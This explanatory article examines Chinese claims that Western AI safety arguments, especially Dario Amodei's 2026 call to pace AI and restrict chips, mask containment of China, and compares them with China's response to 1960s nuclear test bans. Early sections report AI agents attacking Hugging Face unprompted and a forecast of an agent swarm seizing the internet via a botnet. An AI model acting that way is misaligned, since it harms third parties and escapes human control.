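# Chinese suspicion that Western AI safety arguments are a pretext for containing China

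## What does the suspicion claim?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US laboratory Anthropic, called for slower AI development and urged Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Its editorial writers said the true aim was to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global rule-making, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026).

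The editorial is an example of the pretext reading, the view that Western AI safety arguments serve, wholly or partly, to hold back China's technology. Its central word is containment (遏制, *ezhi*), a policy of limiting another state's power. In Chinese usage, the word now refers mainly to US limits on China's technology. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), by editors at the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, dates the campaign to the first Trump administration. It treats as the campaign's symbol the decision to put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a US register of foreign firms to which Americans may not sell controlled goods without a licence. A reader with that history in mind sees an AI safety proposal as the latest of many attempts at containment.

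### Chips, models and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in 2026 include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but there are so many that training takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or wait longer, and can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

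This explains the interest in export controls, which forbid the sale of goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The US controls at issue cover AI chips, the machines that make chips and, more recently, the use of chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that, before this move, China was forecast to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rental by the end of 2027; the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put smuggled chips at another 7 per cent. Chinese officials insist in public that the country has no interest in American chips, but Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that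 Chinese analysts admit in private that their AI firms would suffer greatly without them. The controls therefore hurt China whatever their motive, which is one reason the motive matters so much in Beijing.

A company short of chips can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distillation without permission. A few days before Amodei's essay, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" extraction from Claude and GPT, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a normal practice and the accusation "further proof"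 of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* dates the ministry's statement to the Wednesday, three days before the essay came out, so the "further proof" remark cannot have been a reply to Amodei, as Stan (2026) presents it in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists two promising defences: detecting AI systems that act outside their developers' control, and building infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. It acknowledges that this work is "less developed" than the corresponding work on cyberattacks. Amodei is alarmed largely because of an incident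 in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People who accept that the incident happened may still doubt this forecast. But if he is right about the danger, a system that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would threaten California, and vice versa. On its face this is a reason for the two countries to cooperate, so it is awkward that the warning came with a request for a chip ban.

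### One word for safety and security

Mandarin uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and only the context shows which one a speaker means. At the July 2024 Third Plenum, a gathering that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, Communist Party leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, compares the party's official English, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", with his own more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Both use "safety", and Sheehan reads the clause that way because it follows food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while the control of AI-generated content comes up in a different part of the document. But the clause also comes straight after a call for stronger cybersecurity,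 in a chapter on national security. Sheehan thinks that when party leaders used an older formula, that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", they mostly meant national security and sovereign control of the technology.

The confusion affects how analysts read a pledge from December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a 人工智能安全承诺, an "AI *anquan* commitment", whose English version used the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took it as evidence that developers in both countries agree on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, disagrees. He notes that ten of the seventeen companies also contributed to government standards on *anquan*, which require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions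 and list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Colville grants that some of the other risks match international practice. His evidence shows that the rules put political control first, but not that the signatories ignore dangerous capabilities. A company can screen for both, and because the pledge uses one word for both, it doesn't indicate how each company divides its effort.

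The confusion can also run the other way. An American might support chip controls for national security and slower development for AI safety. English has separate words for security and safety, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both. Even a perfect translation would not remove the suspicion among the specialists who shape Chinese opinion, because they follow the American debate closely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes political analysts in Beijing who read the same feeds, blogs and papers as their American counterparts and distrust what they find there.

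### Four different charges

Critics who speak of a pretext may mean any of four things:

- (a) The fear is feigned. People who warn of an AI catastrophe do not believe in it.
- (b) The fear is real, but others exploit it. Officials or lobbyists with different aims borrow the warnings.
- (c) The fear is real, but its remedy assumes American primacy. The plan for safety works only if the United States stays ahead.
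- (d) The motive is commercial. The warnings, and the controls that go with them, protect a company's sales and valuation.

A single speaker can make several of these charges. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI look more dangerous than it is, which comes close to (a). He also said that talk of a China threat serves US geopolitical competition, which is (b), and helps to justify the companies' valuations, which is (d). He then warned that the long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, which is hard to reconcile with (a). The charges can all be true of a country, since some Americans may feign a concern that others sincerely hold. But (a) and (c) cannot both be true of the same person, while (d) is compatible with any of the others.

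Charge (a) concerns private belief, so more public statements cannot settle it. Internal messages mocking the danger would support it, as would warnings that surfaced only when a measure against China was up for decision. Warnings that predate the rivalry, or that went against the speaker's interests, would count against it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei traces his work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and links to a paper from that year, which is better evidence than his memory. Zhang describes explaining his outlook to a Chinese acquaintance at a machine-learning conference in Seoul: he believes in liberal democracy and believes AI will multiply national power, so he wants democracies to dominate it. The acquaintance, who had spent years around AI, could hardly believe there was nothing more to it. Zhang thinks Chinese interpreters, who look for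 motives in balance sheets and polls, underrate American conviction. One conversation is weak evidence for that, but it shows where the disagreement lies.

Proof that the danger is real would not disprove (a) either, because people can pretend to fear a real danger. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a 2023 paper that listed human extinction as a possible outcome of unchecked AI. His involvement makes it hard to call the argument an American invention, but a particular American could still make it without believing it.

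For (b), the relevant evidence is how people act on the warnings. The charge is stronger if officials cite catastrophe to justify controls on China and then ignore what the same advisers ask of American companies. It is weaker if they defend the controls on military or economic grounds and never mention loss of control, because then they aren't using the safety argument at all. American politics only partly fits the charge. The investor Marc Andreessen named a Chinese victory as the greatest risk of AI in an essay *against* safety regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. And in September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. A president who says this is not using safety as a pretext, which counts against the idea of one coordinated American plan. Officials could still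 be taking the chip controls from the safety advocates' package and dropping the rest.

Amodei openly sets out the reasoning behind charge (c), so the charge doesn't depend on a secret motive. He thinks America's lead, the time by which its best AI models are ahead of China's, limits how much American companies can slow down. If the lead is nine months and they delay by twelve, Chinese projects that did not slow down would finish three months ahead. Chip controls lengthen the lead and so give American companies more time to be cautious. Amodei expects his measures to widen it "significantly over the next 3-5 years". This plan therefore makes American safety depend on China being delayed. Speaking to WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a question from Beijing's side: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts access to computing power, what would that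 cooperation look like?

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies suggested to her that a larger lead is always better. Unless the required lead has a stated size, it is hard to tell whether the lead is a means to safety or an end in itself. A published threshold at which the controls ease would therefore be evidence against (c). So would a plan under which both countries stop and accept inspection even if the US loses its lead, an outcome some Western advocates of an international halt say they would accept. Controls that stay in place whatever China offers would be evidence for (c). In November Amodei summed up his position as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first,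 and for anyone who shares that premise, who leads is itself a safety question. Chinese officials will reject the premise, but he states it openly, so (c) is a charge of partiality against him, not dishonesty.

The commercial charge is the least specific to China. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, argues that Anthropic wants restrictions because Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run, are eroding its advantage. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had already attributed the company's lobbying to anxiety. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly says that what Amodei argues for would concentrate enormous power with Anthropic. Charge (d) is hard to test because profit and conviction so often lead to the same conduct. A seller of closed models gains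 from curbs on Chinese rivals whether or not it has any safety fears. Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips to China likewise fits the interests of his company, Nvidia, which sells them. Better evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead to different conduct, such as when a company backs a rule that costs it more than its rivals, or drops a safety commitment once it becomes expensive. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead, but he is an interested party, so each instance needs checking. Claims from Chinese firms need the same scrutiny. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that the most advanced AI should be available to everyone openly and cheaply, which is how his employer offers its own models.

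Each charge, if true, would call for a different response from Beijing. Under (a), talks about loss of control are a waste of time. Under (b), Chinese scientists can trust their Western colleagues but should worry about what governments do with the results. Under (c), Beijing would bargain over the lead and the controls, and under (d), it would seek advisers with no commercial interest.

### Restraint at home and restraint abroad

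Self-restraint is a limit that a government or company places on its own AI work, while other-restraint is a limit that a government places on another country's AI work. Amodei's essay contains both. Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access much like that of employees binds Anthropic itself. The chip ban he asks for binds developers in China, though American chipmakers lose sales because of it. Some measures fall between the two. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the Global Times editorial also objected to tighter security at AI companies against the theft of model weights. Companies apply this security to themselves, and one worried about theft by anyone, Chinese or not, would have reason to adopt it.

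A country's efforts to restrain its rival reveal little about whether it fears losing control of AI. A country with that fear would want fewer dangerous systems everywhere, including at home, while one that only wanted to win would be just as eager to restrain its rival but would have little reason to slow itself. Restraining a rival does not rule out fear either, since a frightened government has every reason to worry about laboratories it cannot inspect.

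In practice the two kinds may come together. According to the Hindustan Times, Chinese scholars expect that if American politicians slow their own laboratories, they will take matching steps against Chinese ones, because otherwise their opponents would accuse them of handing China a victory. Amodei's argument about the lead supports the same expectation. Beijing would then see an American slowdown, the stronger evidence of fear, at the same time as new chip controls, the measure that Chinese officials most readily take for containment.

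## What do Chinese officials and commentators say?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In the following weeks, Chinese writers made their fullest case that Western AI safety arguments are a pretext for containing China. Some of their objections misdescribe his proposal, so this section describes it first.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, so that progress speeds up and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the result. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an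 extra year or two of study, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies take the time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. Training would continue. He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
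2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law stands in the way of some such agreements, so the companies would need help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify that they comply. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece by the policy writer Aditya Sinha, describes four rising levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the levels in between is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles.

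Amodei's requests about China belong to the second step, because he wants to keep the lead that leaves room for a slowdown "as large as possible", a phrase Qian quotes. Stan reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, and tighter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights, according to 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

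*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for treating China differently. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argues that projects tied to the Communist Party would risk losing control of their systems, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop, but he finds this argument "more asserted than demonstrated" because Amodei doesn't explain how a better model leads to military domination.

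The military reason would hold even if nobody could ever lose control of an AI system. Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in July, during an argument about downloadable, open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he presented the request as an answer to his national security concerns. A Chinese critic can fairly conclude that he wants the controls with or without a slowdown. But AI safety is hard to call a pretext for a measure he was already openly defending on other grounds.

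### Who replied

The letters in the table refer to the four charges: (a) the fear is feigned, (b) others exploit a real fear, (c) the remedy assumes American primacy, and (d) the motive is commercial.

| Speaker | Standing | Date (2026) | Closest charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry | Government ministry | 9 September | None: it was answering a different accusation |
| Global Times | Tabloid owned by the party's People's Daily | 13 September | (c), with a hint of (a) |
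| Xiang Ligang | Telecoms and technology commentator | 13 September | (c) |
| Xiao Qian | Vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University | 13 September | (d) |
| Liu Shaoshan | Director at a Shenzhen robotics institute | 13 September | (d), with parts of (a) and (b) |
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry spokesman | 14 September | None |
| China Daily | State-owned English-language newspaper | 14 September | (c) and (d) |
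| Hu Xijin | Former editor-in-chief of the Global Times | September | (c) and (d) |
| Xie Hui | Researcher at a state think tank | 30 September | (b), leading to (c) |

Neither ministry accused Amodei of using safety as a pretext. That accusation came from newspapers and scholars, who can be blunter and whose statements do not commit the government. Xiang, Xiao and Liu all spoke to the Global Times, which chose whom to interview, so their agreement does not show what Chinese experts in general think.

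### The state newspapers

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), calls the Global Times piece an editorial. Chinese-language reports call it a 評論, which can also mean an opinion piece by an individual writer, so it may not be the newspaper's formal view.

The translations also differ in how they describe the containment provisions. In the English that WYSO quotes, the essay is "packed with" them, while 聯合新聞網 uses the verb 暗藏, "to hide", which implies that Amodei concealed them. This is unfair to him, because he listed the measures openly and said that he expected them to slow China's progress, in a passage that the Global Times quoted a day later. The word for "playbook" is 劇本, the script of a play, which suits the writers' claim that Amodei's reasonable tone is a performance.

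The writers concede that rapid progress in AI has brought real dangers, including loss of control, and that these dangers face all of humanity. *Anthropic CEO呼籲控制AI發展速度*, from the Hong Kong newspaper am730, includes their best argument, which the Reuters and NPR reports omit. They argue that Amodei wants to widen the technological gap first and then negotiate with China, on conditions, about slowing down together. If so, China would enter the talks from a position that the other side had deliberately weakened. This is charge (c), and it does not depend on a hidden motive. The claim that the plan's "true" aim is something other than safety hints at charge (a).

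Amodei says that his steps need not come in strict order, and his November sequel pairs talks with export controls, so the Global Times is wrong about the timetable. But China would still bargain at a disadvantage if the controls stayed in place during talks, and he does not offer to relax them in return for a Chinese slowdown. The Global Times has a weaker case when it says he wants to exclude China from global AI governance, since his third step consists of agreements with China.

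They also argue that cutting China off would raise the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control, since laboratories that share nothing have to discover the same dangers separately. But a China with fewer chips would also build fewer dangerous systems, at least for a time, and the writers don't weigh the two effects against each other.

A longer Global Times report on 14 September says Amodei described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". WYSO quotes the full phrase, in which China is "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Omitting "the autocratic country" wrongly suggests that Amodei ranks China above the United States, and makes his proposals look like an attempt to hold back a country that is already ahead.

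China Daily published its editorial the same day, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had endorsed the slowdown. The editorial called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. It argued that the Americans were now turning to software because curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop China from building competitive models.

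The comparison with a club fits the second step well, because companies in democracies would set the standards before China had any say. Sinha, writing from India, shares this worry. He argues that requiring certificates for models above a certain capability would freeze the ranking of companies as it stood when the rule began. He adds that every measure for slowing China would slow other countries too.

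There is less evidence that the three executives coordinated. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, which would explain his quick endorsement without any agreement between the companies. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI phoned Trump in August and killed a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Musk was praising Amodei a month later, which looks more like a change of mind, or opportunism, than a long-prepared plan. American restrictions had also not moved from chips to software, since Amodei asked for restrictions on both.

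### The two ministries

Guo Jiakun answered a question from a Reuters reporter at the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 14 September. English-language reports quote him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. An English reader could easily think he was dismissing fears about AI.

The Chinese version in 聯合新聞網 suggests otherwise. The reporter had asked about the view that China's advantage in AI might be a national security risk, and Guo's phrase was 散播各種威脅敘事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", so he most likely meant the supposed threat from China. In the remarks these outlets report, he said that AI concerns the common wellbeing of humanity, and he mentioned neither chips nor anyone's motives. His statement therefore fits none of the four charges, but it does fit the view of Kendra Schaefer,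 head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that Chinese progress is the problem.

The Commerce Ministry's statement defending distillation, issued before the essay came out, also accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The statement was part of a commercial dispute that did not involve arguments about AI catastrophe.

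Chinese officials had taken a similar line in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials complained to Chinese regulators that developers were harvesting the outputs of leading US models. The regulators called this practice, known as distillation, a standard technique. They said they were willing to act if it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitment, according to a Reuters investigation in 聯合新聞網's *美晶片禁令下另闢蹊徑 中企藉美AI模型訓練自家系統*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to general use in industry, and that Beijing was encouraging the practice because it makes AI cheaper to deploy in factories.

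Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. But the ministry has an economic interest in calling it normal, because it eases China's shortage of chips. American companies also have an economic interest in calling it theft.

### Scholars and commentators

Xiang Ligang complains that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei says that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, but he also wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Sinha sees the same tension between slowing down and pulling further ahead. These aims don't logically contradict each other, since governments often negotiate with rivals they are also trying to restrain. But they are hard to combine in practice, because each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to doubt what the cooperation is for.

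Xiang also says that Amodei reflects the views of US officials who want to contain China's AI, citing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has called keeping the lead critical. Amodei writes that he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, which supports charge (c). It would support (b) only if Bessent were using warnings about losing control of AI to win backing for the controls, but the remark Xiang cites is about the lead itself.

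Xiao Qian gives more detail on the commercial charge. She says Chinese open-source models challenge Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and in the global developer community. The last point has some support. According to the Trivium podcast, about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, which developers make by adapting an existing model, now start from a Chinese one. Curbs on distillation and chips would hurt the companies that supply the Chinese models.

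Amodei had answered a version of this charge in July. He denied wanting to shield laboratories like his own from competition and said he did not support a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that these models can widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but rejected the claim that they necessarily make AI safer. His denial proves little by itself, but a company concerned only with competition from open-weight models would have had reason to support a ban, so his position counts somewhat against the simplest version of Xiao's claim.

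Liu Shaoshan describes how AI companies could profit from fear. Once people believe that a technology will decide national security and the future of civilisation, he says, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises both its valuation and the barriers to competitors. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that Sinha says could value it at more than two trillion dollars, so the incentive is large. But Sinha also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and he doubts that a company can be said to have captured a regulator that is punishing it.

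Hu Xijin, who became one of China's best-known nationalist commentators as editor of the Global Times, is unexpectedly moderate on this issue. He accepts that Amodei's appeal for a slowdown reflects a growing danger from AI, but thinks it also continues an old hostility to China. He says American companies face problems with safety, computing power and energy while cheaper Chinese models catch up and spread, so people will inevitably see the slowdown as a way both to control risk and to suppress competitors. *美大佬喊「AI煞車」*, an article from the US Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, reports his remarks. Hu's version of the suspicion is the hardest to refute because evidence that Amodei is sincere does not count against it.

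### Xie Hui and the double standard

The most carefully argued reply came from Xie Hui (谢卉), in *中国AI威胁论* ("China AI threat theory", 2026), an article on the state news portal China.com.cn. Xie is an assistant research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank. She objects to Amodei's remarks about a Chinese advantage and to a Reuters report that China is preparing humanoid robots for war. She grants that AI has both civilian and military uses, and that the military ones carry serious safety, ethical and legal risks, but she demands that people judge those risks by facts and apply the same standard to everyone.

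She first distinguishes a technology's potential from a threat. Robots that can run, box and carry loads show that China's motion control and sensors are improving. To turn these robots into a military capability, engineers would have to prove them reliable, settle on a design, fit them into larger systems and deploy them. Xie points out that Reuters itself found no evidence that China had deployed armed humanoid robots in active units. Even a finished capability would not prove an intention to go to war. She says observers who skip these stages can recast Chinese progress in any strategic technology as a danger.

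Xie then alleges a double standard. The same Reuters report mentions that the US Army is exploring humanoid robots for reconnaissance and hazardous work. The United States is bringing frontier AI into its defence and intelligence agencies, and Anthropic has worked with them extensively. On 19 September, Trump announced plans for an "AI force". Xie says that people describe such American work as innovation or as protecting security, but call similar Chinese research military expansion. She asks whether risk depends on how a technology is used or on who holds it.

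She argues that the same standard should apply to every country. If military AI is dangerous, it is dangerous everywhere, and governments should discuss human control, misjudgement, accountability and international law together. If military research on new technology is normal, it is normal in China too. In her view, anyone who considers who has the technology before considering how it is used is taking sides rather than assessing risk.

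She then describes a loop in which the story of a Chinese threat is used to justify restricting China's technology, and the wish to restrict it creates a need for the story. Eventually, whoever catches up fastest is labelled the threat. This is close to charge (b), because she accepts that the risks are real and objects to how people use them. She expects the loop to make everyone less safe, because technology blockades deepen distrust and leave less room for talks. She cites the country's 2021 position paper on military AI and its successive safety frameworks, the latest released that September, as evidence of China's good faith.

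Xie paraphrases Amodei as saying that China's advantage in AI may pose a national security risk to the United States. The paraphrase is milder than what he wrote and nearly identical to the wording of the Reuters question to Guo. Xie then argues against people who treat *any* Chinese progress as a threat, but Amodei's claim is about a Chinese lead. The robots have no direct connection with his essay.

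Xie's choice between how AI is used and who holds it also leaves something out, because who holds it can be evidence of how it is likely to be used. Britain doesn't prepare for a French nuclear attack, although France has the missiles. Beijing reasons in the same way. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of what AI could do in the hands of "hostile forces". Amodei can therefore accept Xie's demand for one standard and reply that his standard includes how a government is likely to behave. He would then have to explain why China's government is likely to use AI for conquest, an explanation that Bauschard also finds missing.

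Xie's question applies more strongly to a sentence she doesn't discuss. Amodei writes that projects tied to the Communist Party will run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He judges how careful a laboratory is by its country. Yet the attack that alarmed him came from an American company's agents, and he says in the same essay that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese laboratories may well be less careful than American ones, but showing this would require comparing what both do, using the same tests.

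## Which earlier experiences led China to read safety proposals this way?

Xie asked whether risk lies in how people use a technology or in who holds it. Premier Zhou Enlai put a version of that question to a delegation from Kenya in September 1963, while discussing a new treaty limiting nuclear tests. China was still a year away from its first nuclear bomb.

### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground and did not limit making, storing or using nuclear weapons. The safety case was strong, because explosions in the open air scattered radioactive fallout over countries that had no part in them. But the ban restricted newcomers most, because underground tests take more preparation and a country's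 first test is easier to carry out in the open. China's first test, on 16 October 1964, was in the open air.

On 31 July 1963 the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". Taiwan Today, an outlet of the rival government in Taipei, quoted the phrase with disapproval. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of China's first nuclear test, repeated the phrase and accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly".

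In the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963), Zhou argued that the three powers had already collected the essential data from atmospheric tests, so they were giving up something they no longer needed. The test ban still allowed what they did need, he said, including underground tests, stockpiling and the transfer of weapons data to allies. He pointed out that the United States had carried out three underground tests in the month since signing. He argued that a country without the bomb would restrict itself by signing and still face nuclear blackmail, but the powers would call it a warmonger if it refused.

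He predicted this last point correctly. Wu Riqiang's *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) puts the American total at 1,050 tests, and most of them took place underground after 1963. The treaty made the air cleaner but did little to slow the American programme.

Beijing countered with a letter from Zhou to the world's heads of government, printed in Peking Review (1963), that proposed the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. As first steps, countries would close military bases on foreign soil, set up nuclear-free zones, stop trading in weapons and weapons data, and end all tests, including underground ones. Unlike the Moscow treaty, the proposal would have stopped the United States from testing underground.

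Washington was never likely to accept this offer, and Beijing may not have wanted it to. S. Sinha, an Indian foreign ministry official, thought the offer was a tactic to give China a popular justification for building its own bomb (*Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, 1964). He noted that China had not promised to give up nuclear weapons itself when it earlier called for an atom-free Asia. Sinha was hardly neutral, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962. But he also quoted the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, telling Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons "are a mark of a first-class power", which is hard to reconcile with a sincere wish to abolish them.

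NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reports that the State Department rejected the charge that Washington and Moscow were colluding to keep China from getting the bomb. That denial was incomplete at best, because during the Moscow talks President Kennedy had instructed his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on ways to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Khrushchev showed no interest. But Wu, too, says that the three powers tried to bring China into the treaty to stop it from developing the bomb.

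Beijing also had a grievance against Moscow. By its account, the Soviet government broke an agreement in June 1959 and refused to supply a sample atomic bomb and the data for making one. Sinha lists the Soviet-American talks on nuclear proliferation among the reasons Moscow withheld this help. In 1963, Chinese leaders saw Moscow sign a treaty that made it harder for China to build a bomb alone.

The test ban therefore dealt with a real danger and was also intended as a measure against China. Beijing recognized the aim of constraining it but was wrong to infer that the safety aim was fake, since the three signatories did stop testing in the atmosphere. China did not sign and continued atmospheric testing until 1980.

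### How China came to sign

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including China, keep their weapons, while others that joined had to renounce them. China still stayed out for more than two decades. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) recounts that China opposed the treaty as part of an American and Soviet nuclear monopoly. In August 1991 Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister that China had decided "in principle" to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. China joined in March 1992.

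Negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would also cover underground explosions, began in Geneva in 1994. By then the United States, Russia and France had announced moratoria on testing, though France later broke its own. China kept testing once or twice a year during the talks (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*). It conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium starting the next day, and signed the treaty on 24 September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

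The simplest explanation of the change is that China already had the nuclear arsenal it needed and could stop testing. The government's statement on the moratorium, in the IAEA's *Communication of 1 August 1996* (1996), says that China had by then built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defense force". This explanation also fits China's later conduct. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that China still refuses to reduce its arsenal, on the ground that the American and Russian ones are vastly larger.

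But China's arsenal can't explain why it waited until 1992 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had the bomb, and the treaty's permission to keep it, from 1968 onwards, so it had as much reason to join in 1970. Nor does the arsenal fully explain why China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. By Zhou's reasoning it should have refused, because it had conducted 45 tests to the Americans' 1,050, and Wu says the treaty locked its programme at a low technical level, particularly in the reliability of its warheads and the design of new ones.

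Concern for reputation fits the dates better. France's announcement in 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it, two years after the killings around Tiananmen Square had made China a target of Western sanctions. In 1996 China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing, and it said its moratorium was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford's arms control centre, adds that Beijing also wanted a peaceful environment in which to modernise its economy.

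The third explanation is that Chinese experts learned to see arms control differently. Johnston argues in *Social States* that contact with international institutions can lead governments, through imitation, social pressure and persuasion, to cooperate even against their material interests. The best insider evidence is the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). Sha led China's delegation for most of the 1995 conference on whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He had worked with American diplomats for almost three years towards an indefinite extension, and learned only on arriving in New York that Beijing had decided to support an extension of at most 25 years.

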